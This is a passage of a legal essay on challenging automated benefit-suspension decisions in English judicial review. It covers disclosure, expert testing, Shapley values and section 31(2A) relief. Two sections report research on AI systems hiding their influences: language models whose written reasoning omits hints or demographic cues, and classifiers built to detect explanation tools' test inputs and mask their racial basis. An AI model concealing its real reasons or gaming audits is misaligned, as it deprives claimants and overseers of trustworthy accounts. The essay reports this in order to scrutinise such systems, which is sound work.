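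Showing documents to the judge alone works for a police report, but few judges could interpret a file of learned weights. Sales suggests borrowing the confidentiality ring from intellectual property and competition cases. In a ring, named lawyers and experts see the secret material and promise not to pass it on. The supplier's wish to protect its product from competitors is then a much weaker reason for the department to withhold the material from the court.

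### When a judge will listen to an expert

Even after obtaining the material, A needs an expert to explain it. The rules allow expert evidence only if it is reasonably required to resolve the case. In judicial review it seldom is, because the judge is not deciding whether the decision was a good one. Monckton Chambers' *CA Public procurement judicial review* (2023) reports a High Court judge repeating that permission is rare, but that technical matters are among the exceptions.

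Leggatt and Carr (2018), in *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor*, widened the technical exception. Solicitors' fees for defending people in the Crown Court depended partly on the number of pages of prosecution evidence. The government lowered the cap on counted pages from 10,000 to 6,000 to reverse a rise in costs that it blamed on an earlier ruling about electronic documents. Officials had estimated the effect of that ruling at £33 million, using an analysis they did not show to the people they consulted. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, produced a report in which the econometrician Abigail Adams said the method was flawed.

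The judges held that a technical error can make a decision irrational even if no lay person would notice it, provided the error, "once explained, … is incontrovertible". If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, the argument fails and there is no longer a reason to admit the evidence. They therefore admitted Adams's criticisms of the official method, since the government's experts had answered only one minor point, but refused to admit her own estimate of the ruling's effect, which those experts strongly disputed. The Law Society won, and the judges quashed the regulations because the undisclosed analysis had made the consultation unfair and relying on its flawed statistics was irrational, as Law Gazette reported.

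This test favours evidence about a model that the other side can reproduce. If A's expert says "I changed the postcode and the score fell from 67 to 57", the department's expert can repeat the exercise and will have to agree. But if A's expert offers a theory of how the model represents poverty, the department can probably find someone to dispute it.

A may not need the exception for technical errors, which concerns irrationality. Since *Powis* (1981), judges have accepted evidence of the material that was before the decision-maker. If a model's features count as the department's own considerations, such evidence arguably includes what those features were and how they affected the score. No English court seems to have ruled on the point.

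Timing is a practical obstacle. Leggatt and Carr said a claimant should normally ask permission to use an expert when filing the claim. They excused the Law Society's delay because the importance of the analysis became clear only when the government filed its defence. A would often be in the same position, since a department might first mention its model in its evidence.

Sales expects that judges may have to hear experts cross-examined, which he calls alien to traditional judicial review. He expects this to be slow and expensive. Tomlinson and colleagues mention Sales's 2019 suggestion that the court could instead send the code to a neutral expert or an "algorithm commission" for a report. That would help a claimant living on benefits, who cannot pay for their own econometrician. It would also reduce the risk that the department defeats technical evidence simply by finding an expert who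 disagrees with it.

### Letting the claimant run the model

Even an honest description of a model is sometimes not enough. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, gave only limited approval to Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, donepezil. NICE relied on an economic model of the drug's costs and benefits. Eisai received a read-only copy, so it could not change an assumption to see how the result changed.

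The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that NICE's refusal to release a working version of its model was unfair. Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* explains that the model was central to NICE's appraisal and that Eisai might be able to criticise it, but could do so properly only with a version that ran. NICE had objected to the extra time and cost, but Lord Justice Richards said a court should be "very slow to allow administrative considerations of this kind" to prevent release. Brasted and Dedman, in *A model consultation?*, note that he presented the ruling as an application of well-established principles. The Law Lords refused NICE permission to appeal, and NICE accepted that it had to release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

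A working copy can reveal errors in a model. Five organisations sent NICE comments after the models' release, and NICE asked health economists at the University of Sheffield to assess the comments. In *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Longworth and Wailoo (2009) agreed that four corrections were needed. The results are in pounds per quality-adjusted life year, the cost of gaining the equivalent of one year in full health.

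| Drug and stage of disease | As first calculated | After four corrections, by patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| Donepezil, mild | £63,749 | £51,700 to £77,500 |
| Galantamine, mild | £59,108 | £48,600 to £71,400 |
| Donepezil, moderate | £31,550 | £28,600 to £41,000 |

One mistake, treating a rate as a probability, made little difference. A more important one was that the original model had mixed patients of different ages together. When the economists separated them, donepezil for mild disease turned out to be much better value for a patient of 74 than for one of 64. The drugs for mild disease still cost far more than the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE usually regards as good value. The effect was less clear for moderate disease, where the original estimate was already close to the limit.

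*Eisai* is a limited precedent for A, because NICE had consulted the company, which had economists ready to use the model, whereas the department never consulted A. But the court's reason for the ruling, that nobody can test a calculation they cannot run, applies equally to a person whose income depends on the result.

A 2018 case about legal aid is closer to the relevance grounds. David Ames, a property developer facing a fraud trial, challenged the fees that the Legal Aid Agency had offered his barristers. The agency had worked them out with a "calculator" that it refused to disclose. The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and held the offer invalid, Tomlinson and colleagues report. The agency had said that it took account of the weight and complexity of the case, but the judge thought that statement was of "very limited value" without the calculator, according to Legal Futures'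 *Client wins JR over fees on offer to his barristers*. A court would probably respond similarly to a department that says it considered A's hardship but will not show how its model did so.

### Houston: secret scores for teachers

The clearest ruling on a supplier's refusal to disclose how its model works is a Texas case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with a statistical prediction, and it could end a teacher's employment for a low score. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it treated as a trade secret. The teachers argued that they could not check whether their scores were right.

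The district did not check the scores either. The federal judge observed that a score might be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code. Correcting a score was also difficult because the scores depended on each other. If the company changed one teacher's data, it would have to repeat the analysis for the whole district, at considerable cost, and other teachers' scores might change.

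The judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, but he did not think SAS had to give up its secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer makes serious decisions using a secret algorithm and this denies people a fair procedure, the court can strike down the employer's policy and leave the algorithm secret. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

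The ruling was a preliminary one under the American constitution, and the judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were irrational. Its reasoning would still help in England against a department that says its contract forbids disclosure. The department may keep its promise to the supplier, but it may then have to make its decisions without the score. A would not learn from the ruling whether the postcode had counted.

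### Changing one input at a time

If A's expert gets a working copy, the simplest test is to change only one fact about A and run the model again.

| Change to claimant A's record | Score | Over the threshold of 60? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | Yes |
| One recent move instead of two | 62 | Yes |
| A different postcode | 57 | No |
| Application made at noon | 55 | No |

The expert can run this test without reading the code, however complex the model is. That weakens the argument from commercial secrecy, since the supplier can let the expert run the model on the supplier's machines without disclosing the code. But the department must have kept the version that scored A, because testing a later version shows only how the department would treat A now.

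The expert should also test groups of claims, because a single case can mislead. In a learned model, the postcode might add nothing to A's score but a great deal to a neighbour's. The expert could run all 1,000 recent claims twice, first with their real postcodes and then with the same postcode for everyone, and count how many cross the threshold in only one run. If dozens do, the department would struggle to argue that A's result was a one-off.

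Without a working copy of the model, outsiders can only compare results. Tomlinson and colleagues describe techniques that researchers use on websites, such as sending a system many queries or creating false users who differ in one respect. A claimant could not safely try this on a benefits system, because an invented claim might be fraud. Comparing the outcomes of real claimants is lawful but less informative. It may show that people from one estate have their payments suspended more often, but not whether the model used their address or their claims differed in other ways.

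### Shapley values and the feature that seems not to matter

Testing inputs one at a time can miss inputs that affect the score. Suppose the department's new model uses both the claimant's postcode and the claimant's nearest jobcentre, which carry much the same information. A scores 70 with either feature or both, but 40 with neither, so removing only one leaves the score unchanged.

The postcode and the jobcentre together supply all 30 points that took A over the threshold. But when the department's expert removes either one and leaves the other in, the score stays at 70. Each result is true, yet testing the features one at a time makes both look irrelevant.

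The Shapley value avoids this result. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it, and Lundberg and Lee popularised its use for explaining models in 2017. The expert starts with no features, adds them one by one and records how much each changes the score. The expert then repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

| Order | Points added by postcode | Points added by jobcentre |
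|---|---|---|
| Postcode, then jobcentre | 30 | 0 |
| Jobcentre, then postcode | 0 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 |

The two values add up to 30, the difference between 40 and 70. Shapley values always account for the whole difference in this way.

The Shapley value is the better measure of whether the department took A's postcode into account. If two officials both distrust people from A's estate, and either would have stopped the payments alone, the estate played a part in the decision even though removing one official would have changed nothing. Removing a feature instead tests whether the outcome would have been the same without it. That is a question of materiality, which a court should reach only after deciding what the department relied on.

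A court should still be wary of a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a score of 40 rises to 50 with a first feature alone and to 60 with a second alone, but is 50 with both. The first feature adds 10 points if it is added first and subtracts 10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Yet with the second feature present, it lowered this claimant's score from 60 to 50. Huang and Marques-Silva have constructed classifiers in which Shapley values mislead in similar ways, assigning zero to features that matter and nonzero values to features that do not. When only two or three features are in dispute, the judge should ask for the score under each combination. In the jobcentre example, four scores fully describe how the two features affect the result.

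The values also depend on the starting point. In the original points model, applying after midnight adds 12 points compared with applying at noon. But if 200 of 1,000 claimants apply after midnight, the average claimant gets 2.4 points for the hour, so the hour adds only 9.6 points to A's score compared with the average. Both figures are correct, but the first is easier to use in court because it compares A with a person who differs only in the hour of applying.

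Software usually has to estimate Shapley values, because four features can be added in 24 orders but twenty can be added in more than two quintillion. The programmer must also decide what "without the postcode" means for a model that expects one. A common method substitutes other claimants' postcodes, which can create impossible records, such as a claimant who lives in Cornwall and attends a jobcentre in Leeds. Another method substitutes only postcodes that fit the rest of the record, but if a feature the model never uses is correlated with one it does use, this method can assign value to the unused feature. A judge who hears that the postcode has a value of 15 should ask which method produced the number.

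### Explanations that disagree

Shapley values are one of several kinds of explanation that experts can produce, and the different kinds often conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they had met such conflicts in their work. The researchers then applied six popular explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, including records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool in *Loomis*. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how they ranked and even whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners chose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they knew.

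In a lawsuit, the party explaining a model's decision will have a reason to choose an explanation that favours it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that whoever supplies the explanation can pick the method and settings that suit them, and that no agreed standard exists for showing they chose wrongly. A party could also deceive the court deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases by race alone. The classifiers detected the artificial cases that two leading explanation programs use for testing and decided those without using race, so the programs often reported that the decisions rested on harmless features.

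Under the rule in the Law Society's case, such disagreements could defeat A's claim. If A's expert says the postcode ranked second and the department's expert, using another respectable method, says it ranked ninth, the judge will probably treat this as a reasonable difference of opinion and inquire no further. But much of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. The court can direct the experts to meet and state what they agree on, and they should be able to agree on how A's score changes when a particular fact changes. A's lawyers should therefore use rankings to decide what to investigate, and rely in court on results that the other side can reproduce.

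### When a language model gives its own reasons

A large language model seems to avoid the problem, because an official can ask it to explain its recommendation and get a fluent paragraph. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If an AI assistant recommends suspending A's claim and cites the income mismatch, the department will want to treat the mismatch as the reason.

Experiments in 2025 gave grounds to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows everything it relied on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek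 R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

An experiment on hiring comes closer to a public decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several leading models CVs that differed only in details signalling the candidate's race or sex. When the instructions included realistic context, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent, with black candidates favoured over white ones and women over men. The researchers found this effect by changing those details in the CVs; nothing in the models' written reasoning showed that race or sex had played any part.

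In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the same question with the places reversed. Some models consistently answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

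The problem varies greatly between models, and these models are no longer the latest. Written reasoning is also more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Recommending that a claim be suspended is unlikely to be that hard. A foreign-sounding name can influence a model's recommendation without the model writing anything about it, and such influences matter most to a claimant who alleges a prohibited consideration.

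English judges already distrust reasons that a public body produces after someone challenges its decision. Sales says the same caution should apply to automated systems, particularly if the responsible official cannot personally explain the result. He would allow some later explanation, because a system may not be able to give reasons on the spot. A model's explanation deserves no more trust just because the model wrote it at the time of the decision. The court should treat it as a claim for an expert to test by rerunning the case with the name, address or nationality changed. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the expert has to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs.

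### What claimants can learn without going to court

Some of this information should be available before anyone sues. Data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Williams reports that European regulators think the right extends to profiling in which a human takes part, and that academics have long disputed whether it covers the reasons for an individual decision.

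The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that dispute for EU member states in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the one-input test. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator had to see the material and balance the interests. The ruling does not bind English courts, but they may take it into account.

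Freedom of information requests have produced some evidence about a real model that resembles the one in A's case. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In 2023 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported that the department was developing similar models for other common kinds of fraud and error, but had only a limited ability to test them for unfair effects on protected groups.

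The department's "fairness analysis" of the advances model in February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to the Guardian article *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (Booth, 2024). The model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. That summer the department had said that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a human always made the final decision.

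The published material omits the details that would be most useful to someone challenging a decision. The department withheld, for example, which age groups the model selected too often, arguing that this information would help fraudsters. The material shows that results differed between groups, but not which features caused the differences or whether nationality was an input. It might persuade a judge that a claim is arguable and that disclosure is necessary, but it would not prove that the department relied on a prohibited consideration in any one case. The fear of fraud is a reasonable ground for not publishing a list of features, but a weak one for withholding it from a judge or a confidentiality ring.

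The government also has a scheme for publishing such details without a request. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, a public body publishes a record of what a tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses, how officials use the output and what risks the body has found. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments whose tools significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Compliance was slow, and the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee (2025), in *Use of AI in Government*, counted only 33 published records as of January 2025.

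The obligation comes from government policy, not statute, and departments can leave out sensitive information. Even a complete record describes the tool only in general. A could learn from it that the model uses address data and that an official reviews each case. That would be enough to write a sensible letter before claim, but the record would not show that the postcode was worth 10 points on the day the payments stopped.

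### Which kinds of opacity a court can overcome

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to deal with, because somebody has the information and a judge can order its release. *Tweed*, *Eisai* and *Ames* all support this, and *Houston* suggests a remedy if the supplier still refuses. To avoid disputes over disclosure, Williams proposes that an official body inspect confidential training data, as a patent office examines inventions, and certify systems that pass. A certificate would reassure a council choosing software but help A less, because it covers only the tests the inspector ran and may not mention postcodes.

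Courts can also cope with code that lawyers cannot read. Judges have long relied on experts to explain engineering and medicine, and Tomlinson and colleagues think the basics of automated systems are no harder for lawyers to understand than the environmental models they already argue about. The main obstacle is cost, and it would help to use a single neutral expert or to have the department run the tests A requests and disclose the results.

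Complexity sets a firmer limit on what anyone can explain, but A only has to prove that a particular factor influenced the decision. An expert with a working copy of the model can usually tell whether changing that factor changes the score. Proxies are much harder to test because the expert has no single entry to change. A would need evidence about groups, which the department's expert could more easily dispute.

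If records are missing, a court may be unable to find out what the model relied on. Under the scheme that let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit, a program checked applicants' tax and benefit records for signs of residence and returned a pass, a partial pass or a fail. When Tomlinson and colleagues wrote, the Home Office did not keep records of these checks, so nobody could later audit how the program had reached a result. If A's department overwrites its model every month and keeps only the scores, a disclosure order cannot recover the version that produced the score of 67. Design documents and training manuals may survive, but they show what the designers intended, and the system may have worked differently in practice.

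In that situation the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, Sales suggests putting the burden of explanation on the authority, which has the information. He finds support in a 2023 case from the Bahamas, in which the Privy Council ruled against an environmental group that had said nothing about its supporters' ability to fund the claim, and in the courts' power to draw adverse inferences when a party fails to call an obvious witness. A would still need some sign of a fault, such as the fairness analysis of the advances model or a cluster of neighbours with suspended claims. Both Sales and Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether a claimant must show that the entire system is flawed. On the relevance grounds that should not be necessary, because the court is reviewing the decision about A, and a forbidden factor may have counted against A even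 if the model works properly for most people.

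## Whether proof of a bad factor undoes the decision

Suppose a judge rules that the hour at which someone applies is a prohibited consideration, and the department admits that the hour added 12 points to claimant A's score. A has proved an error of law, but the judge can still let the decision stand if the error made no difference to it.

### Good and bad reasons at common law

The common law test comes from a dispute about 39 acres of green belt near St Albans, which Estates Gazette's *Simplex G E (Holdings) Ltd and another v Secretary of State* reports in full. A planning inspector recommended taking the land out of the green belt and studying other uses for it. The council kept it in, and the study never took place. The owner, Simplex, later sought permission to build there. The Secretary of State refused in a letter that wrongly said the council had studied the area before deciding to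 keep it as green belt. A High Court judge accepted that this was a mistake but saw no reason to think it had affected the result.

The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal in 1988. Lord Justice Purchas held that the refusal could stand only if the minister would necessarily have made the same decision without the mistake. Simplex did not have to show that he would have decided differently, or even that he probably would have.

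The minister also had sound reasons for refusing, so Purchas reviewed the cases on decisions that rest on both good and bad reasons. An irrelevant factor normally invalidates such a decision if its influence was substantial, even if it was not the main reason. But the decision may survive if the bad factor worked in the claimant's favour, so a challenge by someone whose score the postcode had lowered could fail. It also survives if the reasons "can clearly be disentangled" and the court is satisfied that the body would have reached precisely the same decision on the good ones. A court usually has to do some guessing to disentangle a minister's reasons, whereas a points table shows how much each factor counted.

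### Section 31(2A)

In 2015 Parliament made it easier for unlawful decisions by public bodies to stand. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court must refuse relief (any remedy, including a declaration that the body broke the law) if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the error. Previously, judges could refuse relief if the outcome would inevitably have been the same, but did not have to.

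A department can raise the point at the permission stage, before the claim has properly begun. If it does, the judge must consider the point and must refuse permission if the test is met, as *Making a difference?* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) explains. A could therefore face this argument before getting a copy of the model.

Even so, the test remains hard to satisfy. In *Bradbury* (2025), a planning committee in the Brecon Beacons approved two developments at a farm without the required assessments of their effect on the River Wye. The Court of Appeal refused relief because officials, once they had finished the assessments, recommended essentially the same conditions that the committee had already imposed. But the judges warned against leaving the error out and trying to predict what the authority would have decided. A court should examine how the error affected the actual decision-making process,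 and if it cannot tell what the authority would have done, the test is unlikely to be met.

Later that year, the Court of Appeal reversed a judge who had ignored that warning. Ms Hippolyte, a St Lucian national, applied to settle in Britain under the Windrush scheme, which is for people from Commonwealth families with long-standing ties to the country. She had spent too much time abroad to meet one of the conditions. The Home Secretary could have waived it but never considered doing so. The High Court judge weighed the arguments for and against a waiver, concluded that the Home Secretary would have refused one, and denied relief. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal reversed this ruling because the Home Secretary had given no evidence of what she would have done. Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*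 says this was the first time an appeal court had overturned a refusal of relief under the section.

A judge may still grant relief for reasons of "exceptional public interest", but must certify that this is the basis for it. The exception is narrow, as *Coulthard* (2025), a challenge to the ban on XL Bully dogs, shows. The Environment Secretary had breached the equality duty, but the last of several assessments complied with it, so the judge held that the outcome would have been much the same. The claimant replied that people had already been prosecuted under the ban. Green and Rowlands report that the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal and held that no type of case automatically qualifies for the exception. A judge must first decide whether exceptional reasons exist and then whether to grant relief because of them.

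*Coulthard* also weakens claims based on the duty to inquire. A department that never tested its model for bias could run the test after A sues. If the results are good, it can argue that an earlier test would have changed nothing.

### Recalculating the scores

An expert can test whether a feature changed a model's output by rerunning the model without it. In the invented example, subtracting the feature's contribution is enough. Nobody can run the same test on an education authority by asking it to forget that a teacher has red hair and decide again.

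| Features counted | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 67 | 77 |
| All except midnight | 55 | 65 |
| All except the postcode | 57 | 67 |
| Neither midnight nor the postcode | 45 | 55 |

If payments stop automatically at 60 points and only the midnight feature is unlawful, the error changed the outcome for A but not for B. A should get the suspension quashed, while B will probably get no relief, even though the department made the same legal error in both cases.

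B's position changes if the postcode is unlawful too. Removing either feature alone leaves B over the threshold, but removing both brings the score down to 55, below the threshold. The judge must therefore remove all the unlawful features together. Otherwise, the department could defend each by pointing to the other. B's lawyers need to challenge both features from the start, because if they challenge only midnight, the postcode's 10 points stay in the calculation. Shapley values do not help here because they measure reliance.

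An expert can recalculate the score without the error, and the judge does not have to decide whether B deserves the money. When payments stop automatically, nobody makes a judgement about the individual claim, so the new score shows how the error affected the process that the department actually used. This may look like the exercise that *Bradbury* forbids, but the judges in that case were concerned about courts forming their own view of the merits.

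### Why subtraction can mislead

An official who makes an assisted decision might have departed from the score. Suppose an official saw B's 77 points and suspended the claim. At 65 points, the same official might have telephoned B first. The department could try to rule this out with evidence that its officials suspend every claim above 60. That would help it under section 31(2A), but it would also be strong evidence that they fetter their discretion. If the department says instead that its officials judge each case individually, the court cannot tell from a score of 65 what this official would have done, and B should get relief.

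The same uncertainty could hurt A. The department may argue that the official would have suspended A's claim even at 55 points, because of the income mismatch. The Court of Appeal rejected a similarly speculative argument in *Greenfields* (2025), a planning case. It said that an authority relying on section 31(2A) should explain its decision-making fully in a witness statement, rather than leave the court to piece it together from documents and lawyers' submissions. The department would need something like a note made at the time, or figures showing how often its officials suspended claims that scored below 60.

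Subtraction also assumes that the department would have kept the rest of its model unchanged. If it had retrained the model without the hour, the postcode would have become a partial proxy for the hour, just as the hour did for the postcode in the earlier example. On the same figures, 60 per cent of claimants in A's postcode applied after midnight, against 10 per cent elsewhere, so a simple linear model would add half of the 12 midnight points to the postcode:

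10 + (0.6 − 0.1) × 12 = 16

| Midnight feature | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 67 | 77 |
| Subtracted | 55 | 65 |
| Left out and the model retrained | 61 | 71 |

If the other points and the threshold stay the same, A scores 61 and loses the payments again. The department could argue that the error made no difference, because a model that had never used the hour would have reached the same result.

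The judge should be slow to accept that argument. A complains that the department counted the hour, and subtraction measures the effect of counting it in the model the department used. To rely on the retrained score, the judge would have to predict which features the department would have chosen and where it would have set the threshold, which is close to what *Bradbury* forbids. The new model also gives the postcode six extra points only because the postcode partly stands in for the forbidden hour. The department would need to show that those points were lawful before using them to save its decision.

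Subtracting the midnight points is not neutral either, because the department chose 60 as the threshold for a model that included them. Without them, fewer claims would reach 60, and the department might have lowered the threshold to catch as many as before. A sensible approach would be to refuse relief only if the claimant stays over the threshold on every realistic version of the calculation. If only the hour is unlawful, B meets that test because both methods leave B well above 60, but A does not.

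Sometimes no recalculation is possible. If the department ignored the hardship that a suspension would cause, nobody can say how many points hardship should have taken off the score, and a judge who chose a number would be making the department's decision for it. A department that has overwritten its old model cannot recalculate the score either. Missing records make it hard for A to prove an error, but once A has proved one, they make it hard for the department to show that the error was harmless.

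### One decision or the whole system

A claimant can challenge the suspension, the system that produced it, or both. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that systemic challenges to the profiling of benefit claimants are possible in principle. Such a claim could stop the department from counting the hour against anyone, but it would have to meet a different test. Sales left open whether that test requires proof that the entire system is flawed, which he thinks would give authorities further protection.

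He had already helped to answer part of that question as a judge. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of A) v Secretary of State* (2021), a convicted child sex offender challenged Home Office guidance to the police on telling members of the public about a person's offending history, arguing that it did not explain clearly enough when the police must first hear from that person. The judgment, given by Lord Sales and Lord Burnett, held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people it is addressed to. A judge compares what the law requires with what the policy tells people to do. Guidance is not unlawful merely because it leaves out detail or because someone may misapply it, so the challenge failed.

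The judges kept this test separate from claims about individual decisions. They said in the full judgment, on The National Archives website, that a person treated unfairly by an authority is entitled to redress whether or not a policy caused the unfairness. The same should hold for someone whose payments stopped because of a prohibited consideration.

Someone challenging the system has to show more, but not that every output is wrong. The judges asked whether a policy can operate lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases". They rejected a looser test of "unacceptable risk", partly because it might require statistical analysis that courts are poorly equipped to do.

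No English court seems to have decided whether a model is a policy for this purpose. Administrative Law Matters groups policies with guidelines and operational manuals, and an instruction to suspend every claim above 60 points would fit easily with these. A model alone fits less well, because the 2021 test concerns what an authority tells other people to do, and a model that stops payments automatically gives nobody instructions. But it would be odd if a department could avoid the test by replacing a manual with software that applies the same rule. The better approach is to treat the features, points and threshold together as the department's policy on suspensions.

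On that approach, a listed feature is easy to challenge. If the hour is a prohibited consideration, the model counts it against everyone who applies after midnight, which in the example is 200 of 1,000 claimants. Their cases can be identified in advance, and an automated system cannot treat them differently. Where the system only assists officials, the department can reply that they are free to ignore the points. The Supreme Court discussed a fast-track asylum scheme that survived a challenge in 2004 because officials could extend its three-day timetable when fairness required. A later scheme for asylum appeals failed because its procedure rules left too little room to take complex cases out. If officials can see only the total score, they cannot discount the midnight points, and the department's system is closer to the second scheme.

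Proxies are much harder to attack in this way, because proving them takes the kind of statistical exercise the judges wanted to avoid. They also said a court should be able to assess a policy when the authority issues it, before anyone has seen how it works. This objection is weaker for a model, because an expert can run it on past claims before it goes live. A judge could distinguish the 2021 case for that reason, but the argument is untested.

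A claim must identify the decision it challenges. In *RAMFEL* (2026), the claimants complained that the Home Office left many migrants without documents to prove their right to stay while it gradually introduced electronic visas, but they did not challenge any particular decision. According to Green and Rowlands, the Court of Appeal refused all relief because the Home Office had prepared its evidence for a different case from the one that emerged at the hearing. A should therefore name both the suspension and the decision to use the midnight feature.

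### What a court could order

If A won the individual claim, the judge would normally quash the suspension, and the department would have to decide again without counting the hour. The new decision might still go against A, just as Ms Hippolyte won her appeal without winning a right to settle. B would get no order if only the use of the hour was unlawful. The judge might still record in the judgment that the department broke the law, which would help other claimants.

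Section 31(2A) could also apply to B in a claim against the system, because it refers to the outcome "for the applicant". B would have to argue that the number of other people affected amounts to an exceptional public interest, and *Coulthard* suggests that large numbers will not always be enough. A campaign group planning a test case should choose a claimant like A, whose score drops below the threshold.

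If a challenge to the system succeeds, the judge could declare that counting the hour is unlawful, quash the instruction to use it or prohibit its further use. Sales hopes that judges will find orders that give an authority time to correct a generally effective system instead of scrapping it. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 makes this easier by letting a judge postpone the effect of a quashing order or limit its effect on the past. In this example, claimants would go on losing payments because of the hour while the order was postponed, but the department could avoid that by setting the midnight points to zero while it builds a replacement.

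Past decisions are more difficult. Sales notes that by the time one claimant wins, an authority may have made many similar unlawful decisions. Judges have said they will enforce the law even if chaos follows, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case where a court expected chaos and still granted relief. A ruling for A would not itself quash anyone else's suspension, and most of the others would have missed the three-month time limit.

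A model can make this problem more manageable because the department, if it has kept its records, can rerun every past claim without the midnight points and list the people whose scores drop below 60. It could then restore their payments or have an official reconsider their claims, without reopening every suspension. A department could not produce such a list if a caseworker had secretly held late-night applications against people.

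If the judge's order only forbids the department to use the hour as an input, the department can retrain the model, score A at 61 and stop the payments again. A would then need a second claim, about whether the six extra postcode points are a proxy for the hour. A declaration that the department must not count the hour "directly or through other features" would deal with that, but the department might not know how to comply without testing every feature that correlates with the time of application.
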